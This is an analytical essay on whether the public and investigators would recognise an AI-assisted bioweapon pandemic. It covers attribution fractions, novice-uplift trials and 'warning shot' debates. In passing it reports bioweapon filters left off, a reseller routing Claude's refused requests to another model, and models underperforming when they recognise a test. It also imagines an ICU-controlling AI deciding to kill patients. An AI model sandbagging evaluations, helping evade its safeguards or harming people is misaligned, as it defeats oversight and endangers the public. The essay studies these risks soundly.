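The police could bring up AI themselves. In August 2026, officers in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, an article from the terrorism research centre ICCT, reports that they withheld most details but disclosed that the teenager had allegedly used AI in the planning. Detectives who expect a suspect to have used a chatbot will check for it earlier than the detectives in Florida apparently did.

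### June: a man with a laptop, or a foreign government

The FBI arrests a man in June. If he is a virologist, reporters will ask the laboratory that trained him who was supervising him, as they did when prosecutors blamed an Army scientist for the anthrax letters. If he is a bookkeeper who dropped out of a biology degree, they will ask how he knew what to do. AI is an obvious answer, and commentators will offer it before anyone has read his messages. That answer could be wrong, since he might have had a skilled friend or a lot of luck.

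The story changes if no one is arrested and intelligence agencies instead conclude that a foreign state was responsible. They announce this with "high confidence" but publish little of the evidence. Retired generals and the president's allies talk about an act of war. That state's scientists may have used AI every day, but few people would ask about it, because they expect a government with its own laboratories not to need a chatbot. The evidence would also be hard to get, because American detectives can't seize a computer in a foreign weapons institute. AI would make the headline only if a defector or an AI company revealed something startling, and even then it would compete for attention with a possible war.

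### September: the records

Suppose the FBI was right about the bookkeeper. In September, six months after the first patients fell ill, a court filing reveals that he had spent much of the previous year talking to a commercial chatbot about biology. Most people have been calling the disaster a terrorist attack since April.

What happens next depends on what else is in the filing. If the attacker had only asked the chatbot a list of dull questions, the press would give them a paragraph, much as it did with Livelsberger's after the explosion in Las Vegas. If the chatbot had warmly encouraged him, the story would make the front page. An internal email showing that the company had noticed him and done nothing would hurt the company most, because coverage would shift from the criminal's cleverness to the company's negligence, and bereaved families could sue over it.

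Such a story could also include lapses that had nothing to do with the attacker. In August, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's filters against bioweapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Nobody has linked the lapse to an attack, but after a pandemic, a plaintiff's lawyer would tell the jury about it if the judge allowed it.

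The company would answer that the man had lied about his purpose, that the chatbot had refused him many times, and that most of what it told him was in textbooks.

A much milder version of this has already happened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot, Claude, in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned the accounts, withheld the scientists' names and countries, and did not claim that any of them had meant harm. Volz reported in a New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

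Nobody had died, and the news outlets were all working from the same document, but their headlines suggested different culprits. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* is about scientists. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* is about the technology, and it leaves out the word "possible". Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* also mentions "Iran-linked cases" in its headline. A hurried reader would conclude that Iran was behind the biological weapons efforts, although Anthropic had named no country in the biological cases.

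Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who had read the report before publication, told The New York Times that it showed "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, instead blamed gaps in AI safety rules, in the screening of DNA orders and in the oversight of risky research. If readers can draw this many explanations from one careful document about five cases, they would draw more from a court filing about a pandemic.

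### Putting a number on AI's part

Even if everyone accepted that the bookkeeper had used a chatbot, they would disagree about how much it had mattered. Epidemiologists have a standard measure for questions like this, the *attributable fraction*:

(p1 − p0) / p1

Here p1 is the attacker's chance of success with AI, and p0 is the chance without it. If the same attempt happened thousands of times, the fraction would be the share of successes that AI added.

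Suppose the bookkeeper's chance was 2 per cent without AI and 5 per cent with it. The fraction is (5 − 2)/5, or 60 per cent. For a state programme whose chance rises from 30 to 33 per cent, it is (33 − 30)/33, or about 9 per cent. AI adds three percentage points in both cases, so a hundred attempts of either kind would lead to three extra disasters. But the amateurs would have five successes, while the states would have 33, including 30 they would have managed without AI.

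*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) argues that states may gain less from AI in relative terms because they are already so capable, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists and advanced equipment.

Epidemiologists use the measure for diseases that have several causes. If smokers are 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, 95 per cent of smokers' cases are attributable to smoking.

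Climate scientists have a problem closer to the bookkeeper's, because each heatwave happens only once. They run climate models many times, with and without the effects of human activity, and compare how often extreme weather appears. In 2004 Peter Stott and two colleagues used this approach on the European heatwave of summer 2003. They concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a summer, which means an attributable fraction of at least one half.

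Researchers in their field also learned that the answer depends on the exact question. One team found that the Russian heatwave of 2010 was mainly natural, and another found that climate change had made such a record much more likely. Friederike Otto and colleagues showed in 2012 that both could be right, because warming had added little to the heatwave's temperature but had greatly raised the odds of such extreme heat.

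An outbreak can have the same ambiguity. If AI also made the state's virus deadlier, so that a successful attack killed 2,000 people instead of 1,000, the expected number of deaths per attempt would rise from 300 (30 per cent of 1,000) to 660 (33 per cent of 2,000). AI would then account for 55 per cent of the expected deaths but only 9 per cent of the successful attacks.

People can also disagree about what "without AI" means. The bookkeeper's chance might have been 2 per cent with no AI at all but 4.5 per cent with a free model he could have downloaded instead. The fraction would then be 60 per cent for AI in general and 10 per cent for the company whose chatbot he chose, since (5 − 4.5)/5 is 0.1. Both figures would be correct, but a campaigner against AI would quote the first and the company's lawyer would quote the second.

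### Why the number doesn't settle the blame

AI's fraction of 60 per cent is not its share of the responsibility, because the fractions for causes that need one another often add up to more than 100 per cent. The bookkeeper's fraction is 100 per cent, because without him there would have been no attack. If a supplier had failed to check his order, and a proper check would have stopped four out of five such attacks, the supplier's fraction would be 80 per cent and the three would total 240 per cent. Nobody can therefore use the fractions to divide damages or guilt.

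American courts sometimes reason similarly in cases about drugs and chemicals. If exposure to a chemical more than doubles the risk of an illness, the attributable fraction is above one half, and a judge may accept that the chemical more likely than not caused a particular patient's illness. By that test, AI would be a cause of the bookkeeper's attack but not of the state's. A court would also have to decide on foreseeability and proximate cause, which do not depend on p1 and p0.

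Public blame depends even less on the arithmetic. Carro and Lagnado's participants thought the bank's losses would have been much less likely without the AI than without the man who gave the order, but they still blamed the man most. The bookkeeper's neighbours would probably also blame the bookkeeper most, whether the fraction was 60 or 90 per cent.

### Why nobody knows the two chances

All the chances above are invented because no one can measure the real ones. The best attempt so far is by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model steps in making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best language models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

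Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), so AI had no detectable benefit on the main measure. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks and tended to get further before giving up. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

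Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Applying the formula to these and other published results gives a wide choice of answers:

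| Evidence | Result without AI | Result with AI | Fraction it would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the trial | 12% | 27% | 56% |
| Core tasks in the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | Below zero |
| Pooled estimate for a typical task | 1 | 1.42 times as likely | 30%, with a range from below zero to 62% |
| Biology tasks on a computer | 1 | 4.16 times as accurate | 76% |

The last row comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study in which novices spent up to 13 hours on computer-based problems. With AI, they beat experts on several of the tests. But answering questions accurately does not show that someone could succeed in a laboratory, so 76 per cent applies at best to the part of an attack done on a computer. The trial by Hong and colleagues also differed from a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their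 own materials, but a real attacker might have more than eight weeks.

The models in the trial are also about a year and a half old. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that a large study can take months while models improve from week to week. It proposes predicting a new model's uplift from cheaper tests and saving human trials for spot checks. But a model that recognises such a test may perform below its ability, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

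Developers' assessments have become less reassuring. Anthropic (2026) called its verdict on Mythos 5, released in June, much less clear than earlier ones, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 concluded with some uncertainty that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic training to make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that conclusion and noted how much it depended on labour-intensive evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted a similar verdict on the next model in November but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

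None of these assessments gives a p1 or a p0. At the bookkeeper's trial, an expert for the families could cite the system card, and an expert for the company could cite the study with 153 novices. A jury would have trouble choosing between the two experts, especially if the chatbot he used was newer than both sources.

### Would a pandemic be a "warning shot"?

Some people who fear much more powerful AI expect a smaller disaster, which they call a *warning shot*, to persuade everyone else before it is too late. Others who share the fear think this is wishful, largely because people might not label the event an AI disaster.

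In August 2026, a group of writers who want to halt the development of more powerful AI listed what a warning shot would need. Among other things, it would have to be shocking and sudden, and turn people against further AI development. People would also have to see AI as the cause, whether or not it was. The writers thought a pandemic would easily be shocking enough but doubted that the public would connect it with AI. Investigators often fail to find a pandemic's origin, and historians still disagree about that of the 1918 influenza. Even if investigators solved the case, they might not discover that the attacker had used AI, since the usual methods of tracing a disease cannot show what software somebody used. The AI company might not have kept the attacker's conversations, or might prefer to hide them.

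They also doubted that people would turn against AI if the attacker's use of it did become known. By then AI would be helping to develop treatments, and the pandemic could become an argument for more AI.

*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines how AI companies would make that argument after a terrorist used AI to create a bioweapon. They might say that the danger had always been "AI being wielded by the wrong hands" and that they must hurry to build a better AI for defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they might say that the model had been too stupid to notice and that they needed to build a smarter one. The page concedes that this may be too cynical. But companies have already made milder versions of the argument. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example,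 OpenAI concluded that defenders needed access to powerful models.

Misuse would also be a fair description of the bookkeeper's attack, because he, rather than the chatbot, chose to kill people. The people most worried about AI fear systems that pursue their own goals, and a chatbot that answers a murderer's questions is weak evidence about such systems. Someone could accept every fact in the court filing and call the pandemic an AI disaster without becoming more worried about runaway AI.

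Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to waiting for disasters. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) argues that they would usually cause confusion. In her example, an AI that controls equipment in intensive care units decides that the patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them. The news arrives one hospital at a time. The first explanation to reach the national news is a power cut, another hospital blames a faulty software update, and one family suspects murder. By the time investigators establish the truth, much of the public has lost interest or does not believe it.

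In Elmore's example, the AI itself decides to kill. The bookkeeper's chatbot only advised him, so his case should be harder still to recognise as an AI disaster. Elmore proposes teaching people beforehand what to look for. She runs a group that does this, so she has an interest in the conclusion, but it agrees with Birkland's finding that focusing events have more effect when organised groups are ready to use them. A commenter under her post quotes a sharper objection, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so two people can watch the same disaster and disagree about whether it was a warning.

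### Reasons to expect the link to come out

The sceptics may be too pessimistic about the evidence. AI companies keep records, and some examine them for misuse. Anthropic found its five cases by investigating its own users, and in at least one case it shared what it had learned with the authorities.

That case also shows the limits. The scientists had been reaching Claude through a reseller, which hid the content of their work by using a service that retains no data. The reseller sent some of the requests that Claude refused to another company's model. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator was back within days. A company also gets credit for disclosing a near miss, but disclosing a part in a pandemic would invite lawsuits from bereaved families. I expect the decisive records to come from a search warrant or a leak more often than from the company's own disclosure.

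Once investigators have a suspect, they can seize his devices, which may hold copies of conversations that the company has deleted. A 1986 American law also lets them require communications companies to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they apply for a warrant. Courts may not agree that this law covers every chatbot, and investigators cannot use it to recover anything a company never stored.

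Without a suspect, investigators would have to ask companies which users had shown interest in this kind of virus before anyone fell ill. Police in Denver tried something similar after an arson attack killed five people in 2020. They obtained a warrant that made Google identify people who had searched for the address of the house. In 2023 Colorado's supreme court let prosecutors use the results because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not declare such searches lawful in general. A search for people interested in viruses would also include many students and scientists, so it might take months to find the bookkeeper among them.

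The other reply is that the public may not need much evidence. People suspected AI within days of the Minab strike and the November outages, with little or no evidence. If perception is what counts, a frightened and already suspicious public might call the pandemic an AI disaster in March, long before the bookkeeper's arrest. This is the best argument against the sceptics, who may have underestimated how quickly attitudes to AI have changed.

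But in March this suspicion would be one rumour among many, probably that a runaway AI had made the virus by itself, and officials would say truthfully that they had no evidence for it. When the court filing showed six months later, in September, that a chatbot had coached the man who released the virus, some people would think they had heard this before and that it had turned out to be false.
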